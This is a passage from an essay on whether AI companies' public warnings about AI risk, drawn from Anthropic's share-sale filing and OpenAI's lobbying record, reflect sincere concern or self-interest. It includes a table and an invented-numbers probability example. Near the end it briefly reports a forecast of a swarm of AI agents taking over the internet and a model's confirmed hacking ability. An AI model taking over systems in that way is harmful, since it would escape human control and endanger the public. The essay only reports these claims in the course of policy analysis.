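Readers disagreed about how frank the document was. Mills called it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, and thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that it barely covered risks to everyone else and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. These judgments are compatible. The document is frank by the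 standards of share sales, but securities law focuses on risks to investors, and a catastrophe would also harm people who own no shares.

Anthropic's business plan is more revealing than its list of risks. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later, Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of that same process. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely do both. But people who buy shares because of the plan will have a financial reason to oppose the limit. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of share, which would help them resist pressure from those shareholders if they wanted to.

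Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's founders presented the share sale as part of their mission to reduce AI's dangers. Money can fund safety research, but it also pays for more powerful models. The founders' argument is weak evidence of their motives because it can justify almost any profitable decision.

### Testing three explanations

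The warnings could come from sincere concern, self-interest, or both. Each explanation predicts different behavior that outsiders can observe.

| | Sincere concern | Self-interest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that bind the company itself | Supports them even when they are expensive | Supports them when rivals lose more | Supports them but prefers affordable versions |
| Position as a bill nears passage | Stays firm | Turns against strict provisions | Supports the goal and bargains over the cost |
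| Costs accepted without a rule | Accepts substantial ones | Accepts only those that pay for themselves | Accepts limited ones |
| Employees' views | As worried as the public warnings | Calmer than the public warnings | Worried, but often overruled |

An example with invented numbers shows how much a company's support for a rule can reveal about its motives. Suppose the company is equally likely to be sincerely concerned or self-interested. A sincere company would support the rule 80% of the time, and a self-interested one only 20% of the time because the rule is expensive. If the company supports the rule, the probability that it is sincere rises from 50% to 80%. But if the rule would also hurt rivals, a self-interested company might support it 60% of the time, and the same support would raise the probability only to about 57%.

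Anthropic supported SB 53 and Illinois's audit requirement, both of which apply to Anthropic itself. Its support for SB 53 is weak evidence that its warnings aren't self-serving, because the law mostly required what Anthropic already did. Amodei's request that the government have the power to block models is stronger evidence, especially since he made it after the government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI asked for mandatory evaluations in 2026, but its June plan would have let it release a model regardless of the results.

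**Positions as a bill nears passage.** OpenAI's record fits self-interest best. It proposed licenses in 2023, when Congress had no bill close to passing, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and asked for voluntary federal rules in 2025. Its preference for federal over state law explains its opposition to SB 1047, but not why it wanted the federal rules to be voluntary. Anthropic negotiated over SB 1047 and gave the amended bill only lukewarm support, which fits mixed motives. Musk supported the bill shortly before the final votes, though it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

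Both companies have made some sacrifices that no rule required, including Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's training pause. OpenAI also postponed its share sale, but Basu reported that it was seeking private money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion at the time, so the postponement did not leave it without funds. These sacrifices are small for companies that describe a danger to all of humanity. However, the prisoner's dilemma makes them a less decisive test of sincerity, since even a sincere company may refuse to slow down much alone. The access a company gives evaluators is a better test, since it slows the company down very little. Anthropic gave METR broad access but redacted much of its evidence, and OpenAI gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised.

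VandeHei and Allen reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told the *Wall Street Journal* that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, according to The State of AI. These views are hard to explain as marketing, particularly when the speaker gives up a job to criticize the company.

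But Coxon had joined Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety. Companies that warn about AI attract worried people, so their employees' fear is not independent evidence that the danger is real. Employees also do not make the final decisions, and OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings.

A mix of sincere concern and self-interest explains these facts better than either alone. The employees' fear and Anthropic's request for a blocking power would be hard to explain if the warnings were only marketing. Companies driven only by concern would probably have defended strict bills more firmly and given evaluators more freedom. The mix differs between companies. Anthropic has more often supported binding rules that apply to itself, while OpenAI's requests have changed more with the political situation.

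### Why motive does not settle the policy question

Whether a warning is true doesn't depend on whether the company profits from it or its executives believe it. British testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had reported about Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and that result would stand even if Anthropic had planned the announcement entirely as advertising. Amodei's forecast about a swarm of agents taking over the internet could be wrong even if he believes it.

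A rule can also benefit both the public and large companies. The economist Sam Peltzman, who revised Stigler's theory, gave the example of drug approval. Requiring proof that a drug is safe and effective may protect patients, but large companies can afford the trials more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis had a similar effect on small banks, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Exemptions for small companies can reduce large companies' advantage without giving up the protection.

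Opponents of regulation also have financial interests. Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues quickly, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that strict rules might burden. Wei and colleagues questioned whether some accusations of regulatory capture were sincere, because the companies making them seemed to benefit. Dismissing Amodei's warning because of his financial interest would mean dismissing Jensen Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

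Motive matters more when outsiders cannot check a claim, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment.
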